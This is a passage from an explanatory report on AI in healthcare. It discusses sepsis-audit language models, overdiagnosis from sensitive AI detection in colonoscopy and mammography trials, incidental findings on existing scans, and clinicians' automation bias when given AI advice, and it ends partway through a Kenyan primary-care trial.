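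A smaller American trial randomised 45 intensive care units to start the Michigan programme immediately or later. By the end of the comparison, the infection rate was 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started immediately and 2.2 in the others. The units that started immediately had a higher rate at the outset, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad period. The programme probably prevented infections, but fewer than the original before-and-after figures suggest.

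Besides using the list, units appointed staff to lead the programme, gathered the equipment in one place and gave teams regular reports of their infection rates. A hospital that adopted only the list would therefore be testing a different intervention.

### The surgical checklist in eight cities and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Before and after an operation, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether any instruments are missing. In a 2009 study, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at hospitals in eight cities around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

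Ontario then made hospitals use a checklist. In a 2014 paper, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after at 101 of the province's hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both differences. The results are consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, but not with the near-halving in the eight-city study.

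Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but the reports don't show whether surgeons stopped to talk through the items or someone ticked the boxes afterwards. Supporters of the checklist blame poor use for the disappointing result. They may be right, but a health ministry that orders hospitals to use one should expect some of them to use it badly. Ontario also began with fewer deaths and complications, so there was less to prevent.

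A Norwegian trial avoided the main weakness of both studies by randomising when surgical departments at two hospitals introduced the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been due to chance. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can reduce complications, though, as with ward alerts, the benefit depends on staff using it properly. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker.

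### Default orders

A default order requires less effort from staff than a checklist. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescribing screen so that doctors ordered the cheaper generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box for the brand. Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. The study had no randomised control group, but existing trends rarely produce a jump of 23 percentage points just as a screen changes. Prescribing more generics saves money, but the increase does not show that patients' health improved.

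In 2024, Katherine Courtright and colleagues published a trial of a default with more at stake. At 11 American hospitals, the computer automatically ordered a palliative care consultation for older patients with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia, and doctors could cancel it. The hospitals introduced the default at randomly chosen times, which helped separate its effect from any rise in consultations that was already under way. Among 24,065 patients, the share who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%. The main outcome, length of hospital stay, did not change, although more patients went on to hospice care.

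The default reached far more patients and needed no risk model, since a few diagnoses and an age limit were enough to select them. But the consultations did not shorten hospital stays. A default also repeats any mistake built into it. If a preselected dose is too high for patients with weak kidneys, many of them will get that dose, so someone has to check which patients the default suits before switching it on.

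### A language model that audits sepsis care

AI can also help staff follow a checklist. American hospitals use a government measure called SEP-1 to report how well they treat sepsis. It has 63 steps and takes staff a long time to check. The University of California, San Diego health system normally reports on 20 cases a month, and doctors hear about failures three or four months after the patient has gone home. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check every case when the patient left hospital.

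The trial randomised 66 emergency doctors to receive feedback on each case or to continue with the usual system. Doctors in the first group got an email congratulating them or explaining which step they had missed, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. The model was a small version of Meta's Llama from 2024. It read each record three times and took the majority answer. It agreed with human experts in 92% of cases. The experts reviewed every case and made the final decision, so the trial tested the model and its human reviewers together.

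| | Usual system | Rapid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Care met the SEP-1 standard | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Missed the fluids step | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Received the full volume of fluid, among patients measured for it | 66.7% | 74.0% |
| Went to intensive care | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Died within 30 days | 10.7% | 13.9% |

Compliance rose by 13 percentage points, about twice the 6.2-point average gain that Boussina and colleagues cite from a review of audit and feedback in general. Nearly all of the increase came from the fluids step. Doctors can pass that step by giving the full volume or by recording why a patient should have less, for example because of heart failure. The share of patients who received the full volume did not rise significantly, so some of the improvement may have been better documentation.

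The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, because only 38 of the 301 patients died. The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit or harm. One of the physicians who rated it for KT+, a McMaster University service that appraises medical research, was also concerned that the doctors knew which group they were in, which could have affected which patients they took on. The feedback group ended up with 180 patients and the other group with 121, an imbalance that Boussina and colleagues attribute to differences in shifts and to some doctors leaving.

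A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes and might need less checking by experts, which would make audits cheaper. Hospitals have a financial reason to want cheaper audits because the government ties some payments to SEP-1. Whether patients would live longer depends on the 63 steps themselves, and a 2025 systematic review cited by Boussina and colleagues found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that following them improves survival.

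## How sensitive AI detection can lead to unnecessary diagnosis and treatment

Doctors can usually treat a cancer once it is found, but treatment helps only if the cancer would otherwise have harmed the patient. Some cancers never grow, and others grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis because the patient would have been better off without the diagnosis, even though it is correct.

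### How overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm

*Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening* points out that people often confuse overdiagnosis with false positives. A false positive is a mistake that further tests usually correct. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has a biopsy and, after some anxious weeks, learns that she doesn't have cancer. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The biopsy confirms the cancer, so she has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy. Nobody can find out later that she didn't need the treatment, because the tumour is gone. If she is well ten years later, she and her doctors will probably believe that screening saved her life.

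Overdiagnosis requires a pool of slow-growing or static cancers in the population, a test that can find them, and people with a substantial risk of dying from something else. AI changes only the test, but the other two conditions determine how much harm a better test can do. *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running randomised trial of prostate screening to estimate the effect of age. If screening finds a prostate cancer in a man of 50, there is a 16% chance that it would otherwise have stayed undetected for the next 15 years. The chance is 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. A more sensitive test would find cancers even earlier, which would raise these figures.

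Thyroid cancer in South Korea shows how much overdiagnosis sensitive detection can cause, even without AI. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of diagnosis rose 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, as doctors began to offer ultrasound scans of the neck to healthy people. The scans found many tiny tumours, but the death rate from thyroid cancer barely changed. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites an estimate that in well-resourced regions, almost half of thyroid cancers in men and more than 80% in women may be overdiagnosed.

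Skin cancer may also be overdiagnosed. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* describes an American screening programme that found more thin melanomas without a matching fall in thick ones, and lists AI among the technologies that have probably added to early diagnoses.

Overdiagnosis also makes survival figures look better. If 40 of 100 people with a cancer die within five years, five-year survival is 60%. If a sensitive new test finds another 100 people with harmless cancers, the same 40 people die but survival rises to 80%. Deaths per person screened are a more reliable measure because harmless cancers don't affect them.

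### Why a more accurate detector can make it worse

Developers train image models on scans labelled as cancer or not cancer according to pathologists' reports. A tumour that would have killed the patient gets the same label as one that would have caused no harm, so a model that reproduces the labels more accurately will find more of both.

Screening is also more likely to catch harmless tumours, because they tend to grow slowly and stay detectable for longer. A tumour that takes ten years to grow from barely visible to troublesome can show up at five two-yearly screens, while one that takes a year may appear and cause symptoms between two screens. A model that can detect smaller tumours extends the detectable period by years for slow tumours but only by months for fast ones.

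In the invented example below, a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have a dangerous cancer and 50 have a harmless one. Early treatment prevents one death for every four dangerous cancers the programme finds.

| Invented figures | Radiologists alone | With a more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers found | 40 | 44 |
| Harmless cancers found | 15 | 30 |
| All cancers found | 55 | 74 |
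| False positives | 300 | 200 |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 11 |
| People treated for nothing | 15 | 30 |

By the usual measures, the AI is much better. Sensitivity rises from 55% to 74%, specificity from 97% to 98%, and positive predictive value from 15% to 27%. Of the 19 extra cancers the AI finds, one would have been fatal without early treatment. Three others are dangerous, but finding them early doesn't change whether the patient dies. The remaining 15 people receive treatment they didn't need, but 100 fewer people have a false alarm.

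Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the treatment involves. Many people would accept 15 unnecessary removals of a small skin lesion to prevent one death, but not 15 unnecessary mastectomies. With a different ratio of unnecessary treatments to deaths prevented, the AI could be clearly better, so an evaluation has to consider which extra cancers a tool detects as well as how many.

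### What AI adds in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancer and polyps (growths on the lining). Adenomas are the polyps that can turn into cancer. Most never do, but doctors remove them because they can't tell which ones will. Detection software analyses the video and marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

Few medical AI tools have been tested in as many randomised trials as computer-assisted detection for colonoscopy. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), reports pooled results from 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients.

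| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one polyp | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp that was not precancerous | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Average inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

Most of the extra adenomas are small. Doctors found an average of 0.65 adenomas per colonoscopy without AI and 0.87 with it, but the average for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. So about 18% of the adenomas found without AI were advanced, compared with roughly 5% of the extra ones found with it.

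The gain also varies between products and clinics. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, estimates that three leading products increase the share of patients found to have an adenoma by 15% to 26%. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* tested another system with ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience. They found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

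Taiwanese researchers tested AI in hospitals whose doctors already found unusually many adenomas. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found that AI significantly raised adenoma detection only among people who had tested positive for blood in the stool. The gain came from very small adenomas, and it put patients on more intensive follow-up schedules. A Taiwanese news report, 趙 (2026), in *多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率*, gives that group's detection rates as about 65% with AI and 57% without. In AI's favour, the report adds that doctors removed harmless tissue about equally often with and without AI (around 4%). Han-Mo Chiu, one of the researchers, also argues there that even small adenomas are more likely to show advanced changes in people with a positive stool test.

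### Follow-up colonoscopies and three verdicts on one body of evidence

A patient with an adenoma usually has to come back for another colonoscopy some years later. None of the 44 trials measured whether AI prevents bowel cancer, so researchers simulated ten years of follow-up for people in their sixties. For every 10,000 people, the model predicts these results:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
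| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Additional patients in follow-up | | 635 |

In the model, 58 more people are in follow-up for each cancer prevented, and about 320 more for each death prevented. The model does not predict more bleeding or perforations of the bowel.

Even the model's estimate of 11 prevented cancers is uncertain, because it is based on studies showing that patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to get cancer later. Those doctors may look more carefully and catch flat, dangerous growths as well as tiny polyps. If AI mainly helps doctors find more tiny polyps, it may prevent fewer cancers than the model predicts.

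Three expert panels considered this evidence and reached three different conclusions in 2025:

- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against AI.
- The BMJ's guideline panel suggested not using it routinely.
- The ESGE suggested using it for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to 6.

AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* says that AI helps doctors find polyps, but that the evidence on cancer and deaths is of very low certainty. Sultan's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) summarises the association's guideline, which uses the same estimates of 11 fewer cancers, 2 fewer deaths and 635 more follow-up colonoscopies. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) reports that the AGA also judged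 the good and bad effects too close to call, but neither this judgement nor the low certainty of the evidence shows that the AI fails.

The BMJ panel, which included three patients, reasoned in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025) that the benefits are small and doubtful, while many patients would bear the burden of extra colonoscopies. The majority at the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) thought that someone who has already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept that burden for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The disagreement is mostly about values, so more accurate software would not settle it unless it found different polyps.

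Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA guideline, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that doctors need a version that finds the difficult ones. A tool whose extra findings were mainly flat or advanced growths would improve the balance of benefit and harm for everyone. Doctors could also reduce the burden without changing the software, by leaving longer gaps between follow-up colonoscopies for people with only tiny adenomas. The AGA has called for those gaps to be reassessed as AI raises detection.

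### The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

The evidence for AI is much stronger in breast screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in southwest Sweden randomised nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in European programmes. For the other half, software called Transpara first rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of them, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after their own reading.

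*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme should have few of them.

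| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Invasive cancers among them | 217 | 270 |
| In situ cancers among them | 45 | 68 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, and only seven more women had a false alarm. It was compared with reading by two radiologists, a demanding standard because many countries use only one. Radiologists helped keep false alarms low by recalling only 39% of the women whose mammograms the software had put in its highest risk group. Recalling all of them would have caused considerably more false alarms.

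Interval cancers fell by 12% with AI-supported reading, but chance could explain that, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes further, with a headline about fewer missed cancers. The pattern is encouraging, though. The AI group had 38 large interval cancers and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 48 and 59 in the other group. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona breast radiologist, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that AI appears to detect cancers earlier rather than just more of them.

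### How much of MASAI's gain could be overdiagnosis

Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group (338 + 82) and 355 in the other (262 + 93). Some of the 65 additional cancers would have been found later, at the next screen or through symptoms. The rest are overdiagnosed, but two years is too short to tell how many.

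The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% does not help distinguish harmless cancers from dangerous ones. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, which is 338 / 420 for the AI group. If all 76 additional cancers found at screening had been harmless and AI had prevented none of the 93 interval cancers seen without it, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

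In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and many low-grade ones never will. AI-supported reading found no additional low-grade in situ cancers of the duct, nine more of intermediate grade and 12 more of high grade, which are likely to become invasive. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which early detection aims to find them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets these results as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

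Other figures are less reassuring. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it. AI-supported reading also found 29 more luminal A cancers, a type that usually grows slowly. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that finding these cancers, or the additional in situ cancers, did not lead to fewer cancers of the same kind between screens. The published counts are consistent with this, since the AI group had 32 invasive interval cancers outside the more aggressive types and the other group had 30. But a slow-growing cancer may take well over two years to cause symptoms, so its absence from the interval figures doesn't prove that it was harmless.

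The level of concern also depends on how common overdiagnosis is in ordinary mammography. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates from about 10% to more than 50%. A recent reanalysis by Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues, reported by Хусаинов (2026) in *Гипердиагностика при маммографии встречается реже, чем считалось*, found that the old randomised trials are compatible with a rate below 5% once the length of follow-up and later screening are taken into account. If they are right, most of MASAI's additional cancers are probably cases found early rather than overdiagnosed. The old trials can't settle this, however, because they concern cancers that people could see on older mammograms, while AI adds cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

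Longer follow-up could show whether AI only brings diagnoses forward or also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. If it only brings diagnoses forward, the AI group should have about 65 fewer cancers than the other group in later years. This comparison works only while the other group is still screened without AI. Once everyone has AI-supported screening, it will find harmless cancers in both groups, and the totals will converge even if many of the women diagnosed never needed treatment. Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported screening.

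Newer software may not detect many more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of a commercial mammogram reader on past Norwegian screens. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The improvement was all in cancers that radiologists had already caught, perhaps because many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram.

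### Searching existing scans and heart tracings

A chest scan for pneumonia also shows the heart, the spine and part of the liver. AI can search the scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, thin bones or a fatty liver, and it can search an ordinary electrocardiogram for signs of a weak heart muscle that no cardiologist could see. There is a good case for doing this because the patient needs no new appointment or extra radiation, the computing costs little, and some of the conditions are common and treatable but cause no symptoms.

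Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues tested an AI tool for detecting weak hearts in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. It covered 22,641 American primary care patients who had heart tracings for ordinary reasons. Some clinical teams saw an AI report on whether the patient's heart might be pumping weakly, and the others did not. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients whose teams had the report and 1.6% of the others. A heart ultrasound, the test that confirms the diagnosis, was done in 19.2% of the first group and 18.2% of the second. That is about two more ultrasounds for each additional diagnosis, which is a small burden, especially as drugs for a weak heart prolong life in many patients. The trial did not measure whether these patients lived longer.

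A smaller trial, published by Alexander Sandhu and colleagues in *Circulation* in 2023, used AI to look for calcium in the heart's arteries on old chest scans. In half of 173 cases, the researchers told patients and their doctors about the calcium. Within six months, 51% of those patients had a prescription for a statin, compared with 7% of the others. But 15% also had further tests for heart disease, compared with 2% of the others. Statins are cheap and well tested, and calcium is a good reason to take one. The extra heart tests are harder to justify in people without symptoms, because they can lead to invasive procedures that do not help them live longer.

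Finding a silent condition doesn't always help, even when a treatment for it exists. In the Danish LOOP trial, which Jesper Svendsen and colleagues published in the *Lancet* in 2021, doctors implanted heart monitors in older people at risk of stroke. The monitors found atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in 32% of people, compared with 12% under usual care. Far more people in the monitored group took blood thinners, but they did not have significantly fewer strokes (4.5% against 5.6%). Short, infrequent episodes may be less dangerous than those doctors notice without a monitor. The trial did not involve AI, but AI that searches every heart tracing for hidden atrial fibrillation could find many people with such episodes.

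Searching for many conditions also increases false alarms. If a hospital checks each scan for 20 conditions and each search has a specificity of 98%, the chance that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, assuming the errors are independent. At a specificity of 99.5%, the chance drops to about 10%. Better models can therefore prevent many false alarms, but they help less with findings that are real but unimportant. Small lumps in the lung are a common example, and *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* cites screening studies in which 18% to 25% of lung cancers were overdiagnosed.

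Companies have begun to sell such searches directly to patients. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin on a $249 AI test that uses a woman's existing mammogram to estimate her five-year risk of breast cancer. She doesn't need a doctor's order, but she takes the result to her doctor, who may suggest more frequent screening or preventive drugs. Lin notes that in trials, those drugs reduced diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it.

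### How extra referrals delay other patients

Follow-up tests such as ultrasounds and repeat colonoscopies take up limited staff time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of people waiting or being seen is u / (1 − u), where u is the share of the clinic's capacity in use. Raising referrals by about 6% can take a clinic from 90% to 95% of capacity, which more than doubles that average, from 9 people to 19. Real clinics see urgent cases first, so most of the delay falls on people whose referrals look routine, a few of whom have an unsuspected cancer.

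Additional follow-up colonoscopies could delay diagnosis for patients with symptoms. Suppose a service is full, and each of the 635 additional follow-up patients takes one appointment that could have gone to someone with blood in the stool. If one in 20 of these symptomatic patients had bowel cancer (an invented but realistic figure), the appointments would have led to about 32 earlier diagnoses. In the simulation, AI prevented 11 cancers. Preventing a cancer is better than diagnosing one early, and the follow-up visits are spread over ten years, but a hospital with a long waiting list could reasonably decide to clear the list first.

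AI can also save radiologists time. In MASAI, it added 83 recalls but eliminated 48,444 readings, saving radiologists far more time than it took. Whether other patients benefit depends on how hospitals use that time.

### Where AI cuts unnecessary tests and treatment

Supporters of AI reply that a more accurate tool should reduce unnecessary tests, since many are done only to rule out false alarms. Results from breast screening support this. After a Danish programme introduced AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened while cancer detection rose, although other changes over the same period may have contributed. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a Swedish study that compared ways of reading the same mammograms. Using AI as the only first reader would have led to 47% fewer recalls than using two radiologists, and would have found 98% as many cancers. In MASAI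 the false positive rate did not fall, but 30.5% of the women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 25.5% under standard reading.

AI can also help to decide who should have a scarce test. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women at high risk among those with normal mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who then had an MRI scan. In earlier results from the trial, which Mattie Salim and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans. A Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts found about 17 per 1,000. If a programme has a fixed number of MRI appointments, using AI to choose patients seems to make much better use of them. MRI is very sensitive, though, so the cancers it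 finds raise the same questions about overdiagnosis as those found in MASAI.

AI has been less successful at sparing patients the removal of harmless polyps. Some software is designed to classify a tiny polyp on the screen, so that the doctor can leave it alone or skip the laboratory test. In *COMPUTER-ASSISTED VERSUS UNASSISTED OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS OF COLORECTAL POLYPS*, which covered 1,827 tiny polyps, doctors who used such software recognised 85.6% of the adenomas, no better than doctors without it.

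Randomised trials outside cancer screening show that predictions can reduce both tests and drugs. Pamela Douglas and colleagues reported one such trial of 2,103 patients with chest pain in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2023. Half had the usual tests. For the other half, doctors used a risk score to identify those who could safely put off testing, and gave the rest a CT scan. If the scan showed a narrowed artery, software that relies partly on AI estimated the blood flow through it. In this second group, 2.6% had an invasive catheter examination that found no serious blockage, compared with 10.2% of those given the usual tests. The score and the scan probably account for much of the difference, and the trial did not test the software separately.

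Shruti Gohil and colleagues published a trial of antibiotic prescribing in *JAMA* in 2024. When a doctor at a participating hospital chose a broad antibiotic for pneumonia, the computer checked a model's estimate of the patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower drug. Use of the broad drugs fell by 28%, with no sign of harm to patients. The hospitals also trained their staff and gave them feedback, so the prompts may not explain the whole reduction.

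All of these successes involve avoiding false alarms or unnecessary treatment, which better models should do more often. Overdiagnosis is harder to reduce because a developer would have to teach a model which real cancers are harmless, and medical records rarely contain that information. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* notes that doctors always treat in situ cancer of the milk ducts once they find it, so nobody sees how it would have developed untreated. medwireNews (2023) quotes commentators on MASAI's first results who asked whether AI could learn "the natural history of the disease".

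Doctors can reduce the harm by treating fewer of the cancers they find. Shelley Hwang and colleagues randomised 957 American women with low-risk in situ breast cancer to surgery or regular checks, and reported the results in *JAMA* in 2024. After two years, 5.9% of the women assigned to surgery and 4.2% of those assigned to monitoring had invasive cancer. Two years is a short time for a slow disease, and many of the women assigned to surgery decided against it. If longer follow-up gives similar results, doctors could monitor more women instead of operating, and finding more of these cancers would do less harm. The monitored women's records would also show which cancers progress without treatment, and developers could use them to train a model.

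## What happens when doctors and patients rely on AI advice

Doctors and patients can still make wrong decisions with an accurate AI tool, because they may reject correct advice, accept wrong advice, or leave out information the tool needs. In a randomised trial of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, doctors who diagnosed written cases scored 76% with the model's help and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

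The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully and each case contained facts that someone had already gathered from a patient. Even so, doctors who used the model scored only 2 points higher than doctors working without it, while the model alone scored 18 points higher.

### How a more accurate tool can have less accurate users

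A short formula shows what the accuracy of the tool leaves out:

User's accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the tool's accuracy, c is how often the user is right when the tool is right, and w is how often the user is right when the tool is wrong. In this invented example, the better tool has the worse users:

| Invented figures | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy (a) | 90% | 95% |
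| User right when the tool is right (c) | 95% | 80% |
| User right when the tool is wrong (w) | 30% | 60% |
| User's accuracy | 88.5% | 79% |

Tool B's users are better at catching its mistakes, but it makes few, and they get a fifth of the cases wrong even when the tool is right.

Doctors can have good reasons to discount AI advice. Even a correct recommendation may change nothing if it arrives after the doctor has decided. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that experts often complain of tools that flag cases they already know about. Such tools may be most accurate on easy cases and least useful on hard ones. In the study, 25 physicians thought aloud about complicated sepsis cases while looking at several kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the case, what colleagues had done, or a recommended plan. They valued information that told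 them something new about a decision where they had real discretion.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite stronger evidence against it. A doctor may act on a wrong suggestion, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions affect diagnosis in an experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of sudden breathing failure and were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and fell by about 11 points when the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, but this did not significantly help them notice that it was wrong.

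Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but in the main test the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
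|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted bad advice best but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with it. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they do not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made with no advice. No real patients were at risk either, and few hospitals would buy software that was wrong 30% of the time. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also dropped when an AI missed a cancer.

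Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received a language model's advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and scored 73%. The others received it without planted errors and scored 85%. Handler cites this work as evidence that following wrong advice can be worse than using no AI, but the trial had no group without AI. Jabbour's experiment supports that claim better because it measured clinicians' unaided accuracy.

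If a tool is right more often than the doctor, and the doctor cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, the doctor will make the fewest mistakes by following it every time, so doing this is not a bias. Better models can also reduce the harm from automation bias even if they make doctors less careful. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors accept half of its errors. It misleads them in 5% of cases. A newer tool that is wrong in 1% of cases would mislead them in only 0.9%, even if they accepted 90% of its errors.

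### Trials in which advice helped doctors

Other trials have found larger benefits than the one in which GPT-4 barely helped with diagnosis. Ethan Goh and colleagues, who ran that trial, also tested GPT-4 on treatment decisions and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources, and about as high as the model alone. They also spent around two minutes longer on each case, which may account for part of the gain.

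In another 2025 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues tested a system that compared its reasoning with the doctor's and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly more than the clinicians who used it. A well-designed exchange between doctor and AI may therefore recover much of the accuracy that doctors lose with an ordinary chat window. All of these trials used written cases, so they do not show whether patients would have been better off.

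The evidence is stronger for tasks where the AI points to something the doctor can look at. Handler reports that German radiologists who could choose to consult an AI found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms, and the MASAI trial found a similar benefit in Sweden. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram within seconds, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis may take another blood test or a week of waiting.

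### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, the group of clinics in Nairobi mentioned earlier, has tested AI advice on real patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and often work without a senior colleague to ask. As the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can ignore its advice.

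*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer for every 14 visits) in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

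*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failed | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
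| Died or went to hospital | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |

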